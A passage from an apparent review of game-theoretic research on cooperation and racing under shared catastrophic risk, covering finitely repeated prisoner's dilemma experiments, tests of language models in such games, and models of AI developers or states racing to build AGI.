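| 1% | 0.960 | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| 3% | 0.941 | Cooperate | Defect |
| 33% | 0.649 | Cooperate | Defect |

The risk of catastrophe matters most to agreements that were already close to failing. The last row corresponds to a 70% chance of extinction within three years, the most pessimistic of the published estimates. Even that risk wouldn't justify breaking the agreement for the smaller prize. With the larger prize, the agreement fails once the yearly risk passes about 2.1%, so a 20% credence in catastrophe within ten years is just enough to break it.

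The timing of the prize also matters, because the hazard reduces the value of anything that arrives late. At a discount factor of 0.941, a company that breaks the agreement loses future cooperation worth about 31.8 points. The extra 38 points it gains outweigh that loss if they come immediately. If they come three years later, perhaps because the company must first build data centres, they are worth slightly less than the lost cooperation, and the company should keep the agreement. With a ten-year delay, no hazard is high enough to make defection worthwhile, because a higher hazard reduces the value of the prize as well as the value of the rival's cooperation. Expecting a catastrophe therefore gives a company a reason to break agreements mainly for gains it can enjoy soon.

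### Doubt about the other side

People often cooperate for most of a game even when they know which round is the last. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) showed in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that self-interested players could do this if they had a small doubt about each other. Suppose one company thinks there is a slight chance that its rival always plays tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other side's last move. If the rival is in fact purely self-interested, defecting early would reveal this, and both would defect from then on. The rival therefore does better to play tit-for-tat until near the end. The first company may suspect this, but it also gains from cooperating in the meantime.

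A simpler case shows how little trust cooperation can require. Suppose T is 5, ten rounds remain, and a company must choose between grim trigger and always defecting. If its rival plays grim trigger, the company gets 30 points by doing the same and 14 by always defecting. If its rival always defects, the company gets 9 points from grim trigger and 10 from always defecting. Choosing grim trigger therefore risks 1 point to gain 16, so the company should choose it if there is more than a 1 in 17 chance, about 6%, that its rival has done the same.

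Rivals need to trust each other more to keep cooperating as the end approaches. With only four rounds left, a company gains by choosing grim trigger only if the chance that its rival is also playing it is above 20%. With two rounds left, the company can't gain even if it is sure that its rival is playing grim trigger. If T, the payoff for defecting against a cooperating rival, is 41, the game must last more than 20 rounds for grim trigger to be worth choosing.

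Kreps and colleagues proved that the number of rounds in which either side defects has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the length of the game. Two self-interested players who expect 1,000 rounds should therefore cooperate in nearly all of them. The limit is loose. For one set of payoffs, it allows defection in up to ten rounds at the end even if the rival is certain to play tit-for-tat, although defection should then occur only in the last round.

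Cooperation can also survive when a company knows that its rival is self-interested, as long as the rival isn't sure that the company knows. But it may fail if each side believes only that the other might enjoy mutual cooperation, because each also has to expect the other to cooperate.

Andreoni and Miller tested this theory experimentally in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and concluded that it predicted behaviour well. Selten and Stoecker (1986) objected in *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames* that it predicts that beginners will be more sophisticated than they are. In their experiment, people first had to learn to cooperate, and only then discovered the advantage of defecting near the end.

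### How early do people defect?

Participants in repeated-game experiments play for real money, unlike the *ArcheAge* players. Selten and Stoecker had 35 students each play 25 games of ten rounds, with a new anonymous opponent in every game. By the thirteenth game, nearly all pairs cooperated for several rounds and then defected until the end. This fall in cooperation as a known end approaches is the endgame effect.

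Defection also began earlier as the students gained experience. On average, they planned to defect in round 9.2 of the thirteenth game and in round 7.4 of the twenty-fifth. Selten and Stoecker explained the shift as learning. A student whose opponent had defected first was likely to plan to defect a round earlier next time, while one who had defected first sometimes decided to wait longer. The students played in small separate groups, and by the last game the average planned defection was in round 5.5 in one group and round 9 in another.

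Later experiments gave conflicting results on whether experience makes people defect earlier. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, re-analysed five of them, with 340 participants in total, and ran a new one. They found that people in every study came to adopt threshold strategies, cooperating with a cooperative partner until a chosen round and then defecting. Beginners often switched back and forth or defected in the first round. With experience, they cooperated more at the start of the game and defected sooner towards the end. Average cooperation could rise or fall, depending on which change was larger.

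In the new experiment, participants played 20 or 30 games of either four or eight rounds. Players always got 51 points each when both cooperated and 39 each when both defected. In the "easy" version, someone who defected alone got 63 and their partner got 22. In the "difficult" version, the figures were 87 and 5. Embrey and colleagues used the same calculation that gave 1 in 17 above to measure how risky cooperation was.

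| Game | Chance of a grim-trigger partner needed to justify grim trigger | Cooperation in first round, games 16–30 | Cooperation in last round, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 100% | 19.5% | 3.2% |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 41% | 57.1% | 4.0% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 41% | 45.2% | 3.8% |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 19% | 88.2% | 3.0% |

Almost everyone defected in the last round of every version of the game, but cooperation in the first round depended heavily on the payoffs and the number of rounds. Cooperating was equally risky in the two middle versions, and their rates of first-round cooperation did not differ statistically, although one version was twice as long. This suggests that people cooperate more in longer games because they have more rounds in which to benefit from it. Many researchers had assumed that people found it hard to reason backwards through so many rounds.

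In the easy eight-round game, the round in which cooperation most often broke down came one round earlier with every ten games played. Embrey and colleagues used each participant's choices to simulate play over 1,000 games. In the easy eight-round version, first-round cooperation was still above 80%, though slowly declining. In the other three versions, it soon fell below 10%.

Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017), in *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, had real people play for longer. Their 94 participants each played up to 400 ten-round games over 20 weekdays. At first, as in previous studies, players began defecting in earlier rounds as they played more games. This shift stopped after about a week, and the overall rate of cooperation never fell below 84%.

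The explanation seems to be that 36 of the 94 people hardly ever defected first, which made them earn less than the others from the second day on. The other 58 learned to defect near the end of a game, but had a reason not to do it too soon, since their partner might be someone who would have cooperated throughout. In Mao and colleagues' simulations, cooperation disappeared without such cooperators and stabilised if they made up more than about 10% of the population. This threshold is close to the 11% that Embrey and colleagues' formula gives for the payoffs in this experiment.

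Embrey and colleagues found a weaker effect when they removed the most cooperative people from their simulations, so a committed minority might not always stop the decline. Participants in the study by Mao and colleagues could also have guessed that they were meeting the same people each day, which may have encouraged them to cooperate.

In a survey after the experiment, people who had resisted being the first to defect gave different reasons. Some wanted to be fair or cared how much their partner earned, while others thought cooperating would earn them more in the long run. The two groups behaved alike in the experiment, but they might behave differently before a catastrophe, because people who cooperate for later gains have less reason to continue when there is no future ahead. People who cooperate out of fairness can still do so.

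### Ends that nobody can date

Experimenters can imitate a game with no fixed end by stopping it at random. After each round, the game continues with a known probability, which corresponds to the chance of getting through another year without a catastrophe. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, combined data on 2,415 people from 15 papers, a few of which used one-round games for comparison. They used these data to estimate how often people would cooperate in the first round of a game equivalent to the opening example, in which T is 4 and the grim-trigger threshold is one third.

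| Chance of another round | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5% | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 50% | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 89.5% | 62% | 69% | 81% |

Experienced players respond strongly to the chance of another round, much as the theory predicts, but beginners respond much less. This matters for AI companies because they may face a situation like this only once.

Dal Bó and Fréchette also found that passing the grim-trigger threshold doesn't guarantee cooperation. By the seventh game, people cooperated in 14% of first rounds when the chance of continuing was too low to support cooperation, and in only 49% when it was high enough. The threshold assumes that each side is sure the other will start by cooperating. If a player thinks that the other is equally likely to play grim trigger or always defect, grim trigger is the better choice only if:

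δ ≥ (T − R + P − S) / (T − S)

With T at 5 and S at 0, this raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6. With the earlier prize of 41, if the company left behind loses heavily, so that S is −40, the threshold rises from 0.95 to 0.975. That is above the discount factor of 0.97 that the companies had without any risk of catastrophe, so fear of being betrayed can break such an agreement on its own.

Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021) removed that fear in *Facing the Grim Truth* by having 100 students play against a computer that they knew would follow grim trigger. The payoffs made cooperation the best choice whenever the chance of another round was above 0.5. Students cooperated in 9.5% of first rounds when the chance was 0.1 and in 76% when it was 0.7, a larger difference than researchers usually find when people play each other. But on average, they cooperated too often in games where they should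 have defected, and stopped too soon in games where they should have kept cooperating.

Duffy and colleagues think that some students stopped cooperating because they were trying to guess the last round, when a player who defects gets the higher payoff and escapes punishment. But the chance of another round was constant within each game, so a student who should have cooperated in round one had the same reason to cooperate in round four. Students who scored higher on a test of reasoning were more likely to try this strategy, called sniping, though few of them earned more than they would have by following the best strategy. Someone who expects a catastrophe "around 2030" could make a similar mistake by treating a vague forecast as a known last round.

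Cooperation can also survive when both sides know that the end is coming but neither is sure what the other knows about it. Bruttel, Güth and Kamecke (2012), in *Finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments without a commonly known end*, gave one player in each pair the true number of rounds and the other a number that was five too low, so a player who saw 10 knew that the game would last 10 or 15 rounds. Backward induction then has no agreed last round to start from, and rational players can cooperate until the second-last round. Many participants cooperated beyond the round their number gave. The theoretical paper *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that even a very small departure from shared certainty about the number of rounds makes cooperation possible.

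But hiding the end does not always help. Bruttel also studied pairs who could choose not to learn how long their game would last. Pairs who didn't know avoided the usual drop in cooperation near the end, but their cooperation declined faster in the middle of the game, especially if players didn't know that their partner had also wanted not to know. Cooperation between AI companies that disagree about when a decisive system will arrive could also decline early, with each company worrying that the others think the end is closer.

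### Language models and the last round

Researchers have recently run similar tests on language models, partly because companies have begun to use them to negotiate and trade. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models in 38 games, including a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players received 3 if they cooperated and 1 if they defected. If only one defected, the defector received 5 and the cooperator 0. The instructions stated the number of rounds.

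The models differed widely. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in nearly every first round and still did so 57% of the time in round ten, compared with 10–20% for people in similar experiments. GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated in any round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to round nine but never in round ten. It behaved like the self-interested player in Kreps and colleagues' theory, who keeps up a good reputation until it is no longer useful.

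These results may not apply to the newer versions that have since replaced these models. Cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while Google's models became much more cooperative over several generations.

Models that keep cooperating may also not have reasoned about the end at all. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested the Qwen 2.5 family in a game where each player decides how much to put into a shared pot. People usually contribute less as this game goes on, but the models' contributions stayed level or rose. The models contributed more when the game had no fixed end than when it had one, yet they didn't cut their contributions in a round marked as the last. Teo concludes that they were responding to the general type of game and not reasoning backwards from its end.

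Other tests suggest that the odds of another round have little effect on many models' choices. *CoopEval* (2026) found that changing the probability of continuation did not clearly change how much models cooperated. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), OpenAI's model cooperated every time even though each round had a 75% chance of being the last. If T is 5, as in the example above, a player facing those odds should defect.

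Some results look like resistance to the endgame effect only because the players didn't know when the game would end. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports that models cooperated 89–95% of the time through the last round of a 15-round game. But the instructions didn't state the game's length, so the models couldn't have reasoned backwards from its end. The paper corrects an earlier version that had treated the end as known.

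The test closest to a shared catastrophe is *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), in which players had ten rounds to pay enough into a common pool to meet a target. One model skipped its last payment 93% of the time, equally often whether or not the group still needed the money. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly stopped paying in the last round only if the group had already met the target. Habitually defecting at the end can therefore harm even the defector, if everyone still depends on the last contribution.

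### If the winner can end the game

Participants in these experiments had little at stake. The students in Embrey and colleagues' study earned between $12 and $35, and Mao and colleagues' participants earned an average of $107 for a month of sessions. Dal Bó and Fréchette found that scaling all the payoffs up or down had no significant effect on cooperation, but they compared only laboratory payments. The 36 people who refused to be the first to defect gave up some of their pay, but we can't tell whether they would have done the same if a partner's betrayal could have put them out of business.

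Participants also learned to defect earlier by playing through the end of the game repeatedly. A company can't do that with a real catastrophe, although it could learn something similar from a series of smaller agreements that expire. The experiments are better evidence that people cooperate less when they can gain more by betraying, lose more by being betrayed, or have fewer rounds left.

In all these games, the players' choices had no effect on when the game ended. A participant who defected in round six still had to face the same partner in round seven. By contrast, an AI company that breaks an agreement might gain such a large lead that its rival can never punish it. Suppose this happens with probability w, and that the winner then gets T every year. Otherwise, it gets T once and P every year after that, as before. The grim-trigger condition becomes:

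δ(1 − w) ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

The chance of a decisive win weakens the threat of punishment in the same way a hazard does. If T is 5 and the discount factor is 0.97, the company should break the agreement once w passes about 48%. Adding a 3% yearly hazard lowers that figure only to about 47%. So a company that expects a catastrophe but has little chance of a decisive win should keep the agreement, while one confident of winning should break it even if it expects no catastrophe.

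If w is above 50%, the company should break the agreement however much it cares about the future, because giving more weight to later years also means giving more weight to being permanently ahead. This calculation leaves out the chance that breaking the agreement will cause the catastrophe. If that risk is serious, even a company that is confident of beating its rival may have a reason to keep the agreement.

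## Why might rivals race even if they expect disaster?

A high background risk can lead a company to race even when racing adds to the danger. A hypothetical decision shows what this depends on.

Suppose a company must choose between racing and holding back. Racing brings an immediate gain, b, which the company enjoys whatever happens later. The background risk of catastrophe is q, and racing adds an own-action risk, d, in the cases where the world would otherwise survive. If there is no catastrophe, the future is worth W to the company if it raced and L if it held back. A catastrophe makes the future worth nothing. Racing is then worth b + (1 − q)(1 − d)W in total and holding back is worth (1 − q)L, so racing pays when:

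b > (1 − q)(L − (1 − d)W)

Suppose b is 1, W is 12, L is 10 and d is 30%. With no background risk, racing gains the company 1 but lowers the expected value of the future from 10 to 8.4 (0.7 × 12), a loss of 1.6. A background risk of 20% shrinks that loss to 1.28, which is still more than the gain, so the company should hold back. At 50% the loss is only 0.8, so the company should race. Racing becomes the better choice once the background risk exceeds 37.5%.

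The same formula gives the largest own-action risk that the company should accept.

| Background risk | Largest added risk worth accepting |
|---|---|
| 0% | 25% |
| 20% | 27% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 80% | 58% |
| 90% | 100% |

In the last row, the company would accept certain ruin for a gain of 1, because a 10% chance of a future worth 10 is worth only 1.

All of this depends on the immediate gain. If racing brings no gain until the danger has passed, b is 0 and q doesn't affect the choice, because the background risk reduces the value of both options by the same proportion. The company then compares 8.4 with 10 and holds back, whatever the value of q. If racing added a risk of only 10%, the company would compare 10.8 with 10 and race, again regardless of q. So in this example, background danger encourages racing only through gains the company can enjoy before the catastrophe, such as this year's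 sales.

A rival can make racing the better choice even when racing brings no immediate gain. If the rival is going to race anyway, a company that holds back may end up with a future worth 2 instead of 10. Racing, worth 8.4, is then better at every level of background risk. The company races because it fears losing, and a company with a very long horizon would fear this too.

### Cutting safety to get ahead

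*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early model of this fear. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

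A team gets 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if another team builds a safe AI, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by 1/μ for each unit cut, and winning instead of letting another team win is worth se. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases the cut only makes disaster more likely. The gain and the loss balance when:

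s = μ / (en)

"Racing to the Precipice" models teams that compete to build AI first and can gain an edge by skimping on safety. Enmity, e, measures how much a team dislikes a rival's victory, and at 1 it considers that as bad as disaster. If no team knows its own or anyone else's capability, each chooses a safety level of μ/(ne), capped at 1 (full safety), where n is the number of teams and μ is the importance of capability relative to risk-taking. With μ and e both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take no risk at all. In the original two-team case, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to two-thirds if each team learns its own capability, or everyone's, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to cut corners.

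In this model, a worse disaster makes teams more careful. Suppose a team values winning at 100, a rival's success at 50 and disaster at 0. It would lose half as much value from a rival's success as from disaster, so e is 0.5. If it instead values disaster at −100, e falls to 0.25. With two teams and μ at 0.4, that change raises safety from 0.4 to 0.8. A team holds back a little because, if it won, its own carelessness would cause the disaster.

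### How the cost of disaster can cancel out

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) describes a race in which the size of the disaster has no such effect. Two states compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the thinking people do. The first to deploy is the leader and the other is the follower.

The leader pays a cost I to deploy. With probability π, the AGI is safe and produces a prize worth V, of which the follower gets a share S. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each state D. The expected payoffs are:

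Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The term (1 − π)D, the expected cost of catastrophe, appears in both. A state that lets its rival go first still suffers if the rival's AGI fails, so following gives no protection. When a state subtracts one payoff from the other to decide which role it would rather have, D disappears. It prefers to lead once the prize exceeds:

V = I / ((1 − 2S)π)

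This is the race threshold. A second threshold marks the point at which leading is worth more than nothing, with the danger of catastrophe included:

V = (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π)

This break-even value rises with D. Between the two thresholds, each state expects to lose by deploying but would still rather deploy than let the other do so. Tan calls this range the "suicide region".

Suppose deployment costs 10, the chance of success is 80% and the loser gets no share of the prize. The table shows what happens when the prize is worth 30.

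| Cost of catastrophe, D | Payoff from leading | Payoff from following | Race threshold | Break-even value | Width of suicide region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 0 |
| 100 | −6 | −20 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 25 |
| 1,000 | −186 | −200 | 12.5 | 262.5 | 250 |

Leading is better by 14 in every row. The width in the last column is the break-even value minus the race threshold. Tan's proof subtracts them in the opposite order, which would make the width negative, but Tan correctly concludes that a more damaging catastrophe widens the region.

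The break-even value includes only the leader's losses. If both states' losses are included, deployment is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds 62.5 when D is 100, or 512.5 when D is 1,000. A state that waited for its own break-even point would therefore still deploy too early for the two states combined.

Tan's argument covers only how bad a catastrophe would be, though Tan sometimes writes as if no increase in catastrophic risk could deter the race. The probability of catastrophe still matters, because an AGI that fails yields no prize. If the chance of success falls from 80% to 40%, the race threshold doubles from 12.5 to 25. But this does little to deter racing when the prize is very large. A state that expected a prize of 1,000 would keep racing until the chance of success fell to 1%.

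The formulas also make losing less bad than Tan's text does. Tan writes of the follower's certain doom, but in the formulas a follower with no share of the prize gets zero if the leader's AGI is safe, which is what it had before. If losing to a successful rival instead gave the follower a payoff of −10, the race threshold would fall from 12.5 to 2.5. Some officials might consider such a loss very bad. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" could return in a race for AI, with leaders who prefer a double-digit risk of losing control to falling behind.

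### Racing to keep the technology from someone worse

So far both states have been equally likely to build a safe AGI. Tan also considers a state that trusts its own precautions more than its rival's. If the loser gets no share, the advantage of leading becomes:

π_self V − I + D(π_self − π_rival)

Tan calls the last term the saviour premium. It brings D, the cost of a catastrophe, back into the decision, but a higher D now favours deploying, so those who fear catastrophe most have the strongest reason to race. Suppose a state gives itself an 80% chance of success and its rival 75%. If a catastrophe would cost 100, the premium lowers the race threshold from 12.5 to 6.25. If it would cost 1,000, the threshold falls to −50, and the state would deploy an AGI that earned it nothing, just to stop the rival from deploying a more dangerous one.

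The reasoning is valid for a state that really is safer, but both states can believe they are the safer one, and at least one must be wrong. If each acts on its belief, the more reckless one may well win. The belief can also keep a smaller disaster from serving as a warning. Tan argues that such a disaster would leave the race threshold unchanged if it only convinced both sides that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought, and would speed up the race if each side also thought itself the safer one. If the disaster instead made each state doubt its own systems, it would lower π_self.

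Tan finds this motive in the public statements of Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei, who run OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still writes that declining to build the technology deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". But he also calls building too fast reckless and argues for slowing down. Someone can therefore see a worse rival as a reason to take part but not as a reason to go as fast as possible.

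### Would the rival deploy anyway?

D cancels out only if holding back leaves the chance of catastrophe unchanged. The rival must be certain to deploy, and holding back must not change how soon or how safely it does so. All the danger must therefore be background risk. If a state could lower the chance of catastrophe by holding back, some of the danger is own-action risk, and D counts against deploying.

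The next table relaxes these assumptions but keeps the prize at 30 and the state's own chance of success at 80%. If neither side deploys, the outcome is valued at zero. A negative figure means the state should hold back.

| What the rival does if the state holds back | Chance of catastrophe | Advantage of deploying, D = 100 | Advantage of deploying, D = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploys at once, equally safely | 20% | 14 | 14 |
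| Has a 10% chance of never deploying | 18% | 12 | −6 |
| Deploys a year later, with an 85% chance of success | 15% | 9 | −36 |
| Deploys at once, with a 90% chance of success | 10% | 4 | −86 |
| Deploys at once, with a 75% chance of success | 25% | 19 | 64 |

If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 1,000, even a small departure from Tan's assumptions changes the decision from deploying to holding back, unless the rival is less safe. For example, a state that is only 90% sure its rival will deploy should hold back. The worse the catastrophe would be, the smaller the departure needed to change the decision.

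The third row follows from Tan's assumption that the chance of success rises with time spent on safety research. One reason to expect this, given by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) in *Against racing to AGI*, is that developers who race spend less time with systems at each level of capability, so they learn less about making those systems safe before they build the next ones. If a state's restraint lets its rival slow down too, both could reach AGI with more of that knowledge.

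Tan contrasts the AGI race with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that doesn't strike first normally survives, so fear of destruction deters a first strike. With the numbers above, the threshold for striking would be the break-even value (262.5 when D is 1,000) instead of 12.5. Tan attributes the difference to the fact that nobody can retaliate against a successful AGI. But much of the difference comes from Tan's assumptions about the rival, who leaves a waiting state alone in the nuclear case but deploys regardless in the AGI case. A nuclear-armed state convinced that its enemy was about to launch would also find little safety in waiting.

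Whether it is right to assume that a rival will deploy anyway depends on the rival. The Lowy Institute's policy article *Nuclear fallacy* applies this assumption to the United States and China, describing both governments as aware that the technology is unsafe but more afraid that the other will get it first. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence at all. They see less secrecy and fewer controls on technology than in the nuclear arms race, and note that the US government has allowed sales of some advanced chips to China, which a government determined to win would be unlikely to do. Their evidence about China comes mostly from public behaviour, so it can't rule out a secret programme. They also warn that China may feel forced to race if American leaders keep insisting that a race is under way. That could make the assumption true.

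Tan defends the model as a description of a race already in progress. In an earlier RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, two sides decide whether to start racing, and restraint can last if the harm from a misaligned AGI outweighs the advantage of being first. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* makes a similar point about cases where neither side has to build. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) prove that a high shared risk rules out endless racing between firms that can pause and respond to each other. These results apply where one side's restraint can change what the other does, so they don't contradict Tan's algebra.

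Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objects to the idea that building AI carries "some fixed, random probability of disaster", and argues that the risk depends on how developers train, test and restrain their systems. If he is right, D belongs in a developer's decision. The same view can also increase the saviour premium, because a developer who thinks that care makes a large difference may conclude that careful developers should build AI first.

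### How people behave in a small race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how 338 people respond to danger when they have a competitor. Participants played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In each round, safe development moved a company forward one step, while unsafe development moved it one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The company that had gone furthest by the end won a large prize.

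Each unsafe choice raised a player's risk of a setback that would wipe out their earnings. For players who always chose unsafely, the risk reached 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on their group. Only players who won or tied for first place faced this risk, so the danger should have restrained players more than it restrains Tan's states, which suffer even if they lose. Fernández Domingos and Han's theoretical model predicts that players will start safely when the maximum risk is 90% and unsafely when it is 60%.

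Yet the two groups chose unsafe development about equally often. Players were more likely to choose it if their opponent had just done so, and they tended to take more risks when they were behind than when they were ahead. The researchers had planned the comparison between 60% and 90% in advance but found the other patterns by exploring the data, so those patterns need to be tested in a new study. The results suggest that people in a race may react more to their rival's last move than to the size of the danger. The results can't show how people treat a catastrophe that would also ruin the loser.

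### Racing without impatience

Tan's result holds even if no one discounts the future. A state compares leading with following at the same moment, and D cancels out whether or not the state is patient. Growiec and Prettner's paradox of doom, by contrast, works through impatience. Tan presents the two as different ways the same danger can arise.

The risk of an unrelated catastrophe could even slow Tan's race a little. Suppose a state incurs the cost of 10 now, but there is a 50% chance that such a catastrophe happens before it can receive the prize. The race threshold doubles from 12.5 to 25, for the same reason that insecure ownership discouraged oil companies from drilling.

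Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much of a race could come from impatience. Gan models three AI companies over the same 18-month period as the paper on risk ceilings, with the same 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. Each company runs its own research, and a catastrophe at any of them ruins all three. A company that speeds up therefore endangers itself, and this affects its decision, but it ignores the harm to the other two.

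Gan calculates how much a one-month delay would have to reduce the total hazard of the development period before companies would accept it. If they chose their speed together, they would accept a reduction of at least 0.25 percentage points, which is their monthly discount rate. Companies that choose separately require about 8.3 points. Of these, 0.25 come from discounting, 0.5 from ignoring the harm to the others, and 7.5 from the contest for a commercial prize.

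The effects on the chance of catastrophe are closer in size. A common speed would reduce that chance from 75% to 6%. If the companies still chose separately but speed no longer helped them win the prize, the chance would be 12%. If they competed for the prize but each gave full weight to the danger from its own research, it would be 33%. Much of the risk added by the contest therefore depends on each company also ignoring part of the danger.

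These figures are not measurements of real companies. Gan assumed that racing companies spend half their computing power on research, then set the strength of the contest to produce that result. In the model, ordinary discounting is far too weak to explain such a fast race, but this does not establish whether the prize or something else, such as overconfidence, explains real races.

The danger does hold the companies back somewhat. If safety research became 25% more productive and the companies kept the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But they would respond by raising research from 50% to 61% of their computing power, so the chance would fall only to 66%. In Tan's basic model, with equally safe rivals, a less harmful catastrophe wouldn't change the race threshold.

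If the companies also fear some other catastrophe that they can't influence, Gan's formula adds its hazard rate to the discount rate and multiplies the sum by the number of companies. A 20% chance of such a catastrophe over ten years would hardly affect the race, raising the 8.3 points to about 8.8. A 50% chance over five years would speed up an already fast race, raising them to about 11.7. That is enough to push research to the model's limit of 95% of computing power and the chance of an AI catastrophe to 81%.

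## When does a shared danger make rivals slow down?

In *The Suicide Region*, Tan asks why the United States and China are speeding up investment in AI while acknowledging that it could end in a global catastrophe. Tan's answer is that a state gains no safety by letting its rival go first, but this holds only if the rival will go ahead regardless. If each side might hold back in response to the other, the size of the danger can change what both do.

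### Two states that choose once

Roussel and colleagues model two states competing to build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all economically useful thinking. Each state chooses once whether to race or to pause and make its system safe. A state that wins safely gets 1, and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Each state loses C in a catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if the winner raced and zero if it paused.

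Two equally capable states each win half the time if both race or both pause. Racing makes a state faster, so under one of the paper's main settings, a state that races while its rival pauses wins about 82% of the time. If W is 1, racing against a pausing rival is then worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), while pausing too is worth 0.5.

| Cost of catastrophe, C | Both pause | Race while the rival pauses | Both race | Pause while the rival races |
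|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.08 | −1.04 |

When C is 1, each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race, although both would be better off if both paused. When C is 5, each state does best by copying the other. Both prefer a shared pause, but a state that expects its rival to race will race too, so the outcome depends on whether they trust each other to pause. When C is 10, each state does better by pausing even if its rival races, so both pause. The changes between these three patterns occur when C is about 1.6 and about 8.9.

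If the catastrophe is bad enough, a state does better to pause even while its rival races. The pausing state still wins 18% of the time, and its win prevents the catastrophe. Pausing therefore cuts the chance of catastrophe from 15% to about 12%, which outweighs the lower chance of winning.

Sometimes only the weaker state races. Suppose the stronger state would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice. If it pauses while its rival races, it still wins 62% of the time, so it gives up less by pausing. The weaker state can triple its chance of winning, from 12% to 38%, by racing while the stronger one pauses. Both states race when C is below about 1.4, and both pause when it is above about 3.6. Between those values, only the weaker state races.

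Roussel and colleagues' formulas also show what moves two equally capable states from one outcome to another.

| Setting | Both race if C is below | Both pause, even without trust, if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Luck plays a larger part in who wins | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| The loser keeps 30% of the prize | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Racing carries a 30% risk | 0.6 | 21.3 |

Pausing is easier when luck plays a larger role in who wins, because cutting corners then decides the contest less often. A smaller prize also makes pausing easier, because there is less to gain from racing. In the model, a state that takes twice the risk also gets twice the head start, so a riskier race makes a shared pause easier to keep but makes pausing alone much harder. Trust therefore matters in a wider range of cases.

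Roussel and colleagues assume the 15% based on surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, but those surveys did not compare racing with pausing. "Pause" is also a misleading name for the careful option, because even when both states pause in this model, one of them still builds superintelligence, and does so safely. The result therefore supports developing AI at a safe pace more directly than it supports the moratorium the paper defends.

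### Can a careful country still prevent the disaster?

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) uses a similar model with one important difference. Two countries choose between a careful and an accelerated programme. The first to reach AGI gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If either country accelerates, both lose c, whoever wins.

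Let x be the chance that a careful country still comes first against an accelerating one. Accelerating against a careful rival raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 1 − x, so the country gains by accelerating if:

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 30%. The left side is then 16. If c is 10, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If c is 20, they can settle on either restraint or acceleration, and both prefer restraint.

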